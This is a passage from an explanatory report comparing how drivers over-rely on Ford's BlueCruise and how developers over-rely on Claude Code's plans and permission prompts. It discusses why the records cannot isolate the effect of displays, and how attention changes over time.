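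Like the crew of the Royal Majesty, both drivers could over-rely on a machine without taking it for a person.

### Why the records cannot isolate the display

These records can show that people over-rely on systems with displays, but not whether the displays increase or reduce over-reliance. One reason is that people choose their own systems and settings. Drivers choose whether to subscribe to hands-free BlueCruise, and developers choose whether to turn off approvals. People who already tend to trust automation are probably more likely to subscribe or turn off approvals.

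The systems and their uses also change quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and that the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. The company made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so manual approvals would fall after that date even if nobody's trust had changed.

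The most basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody drives the same Ford without its icons, or uses an otherwise identical version of Claude Code that never shows a plan.

Crash reports also leave out the trips on which a driver looked up in time, and they miss some crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary trips, so they can cover the uneventful ones, but they still don't provide a comparison with the same car without its screen.

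### Attention over time

In the laboratory, people who planned work with language models checked intermediate results less as a session went on. The paid testers did the same, and nearly every request they saw was harmless, which helps explain the decline. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which only 1% of short driving scenes contained a hazard, and people missed these obvious hazards 57% of the time. Bad advice in the convoy experiments was much more common than these hazards, which probably made it easier to stay alert.

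The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to contradict it. A person can get worse at reading permission requests after dozens in one afternoon, yet get better over several months at recognising when an agent is going wrong. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two can show only the first change.

Noticing a problem might also make people more watchful afterwards, but the chatbot records offer only limited support for this. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Biswas and Lin attribute most of this difference to users being more sceptical throughout some conversations than others. When they compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates of the difference ranged from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 8.

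Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual commands, but Anthropic gives only the overall rate for plans. For goal displays, it would be most useful to know how that rate changes as users gain experience. If the rate falls towards 3%, users are either getting better plans or no longer reading them.
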